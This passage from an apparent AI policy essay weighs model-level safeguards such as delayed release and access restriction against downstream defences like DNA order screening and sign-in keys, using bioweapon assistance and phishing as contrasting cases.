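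However, context defences depend on many people acting. Volunteer maintainers have more vulnerability reports than they can handle, small DNA suppliers may not screen orders, and staff click through their training in seconds. When a new capability arrives faster than these people can respond, a context-first policy leaves a period when the harm is possible but the defence isn't ready. Developers can shorten that period by delaying release or restricting access, provided that defenders use the extra time to prepare.

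Settling the disagreement therefore depends on three facts that differ between threats: whether attackers can use another model, how much a change to the weights would hinder legitimate work, and how quickly the people downstream can prepare. For detailed help with a biological weapon, the first two currently give developers of closed models good reason to act early, because the strongest safeguards are on some of the most capable models and few honest users need the blocked answers. For phishing, attackers can use nearly any model and a restriction would affect nearly everyone who needs email, so additional money is probably better spent on sign-in keys and payment checks.
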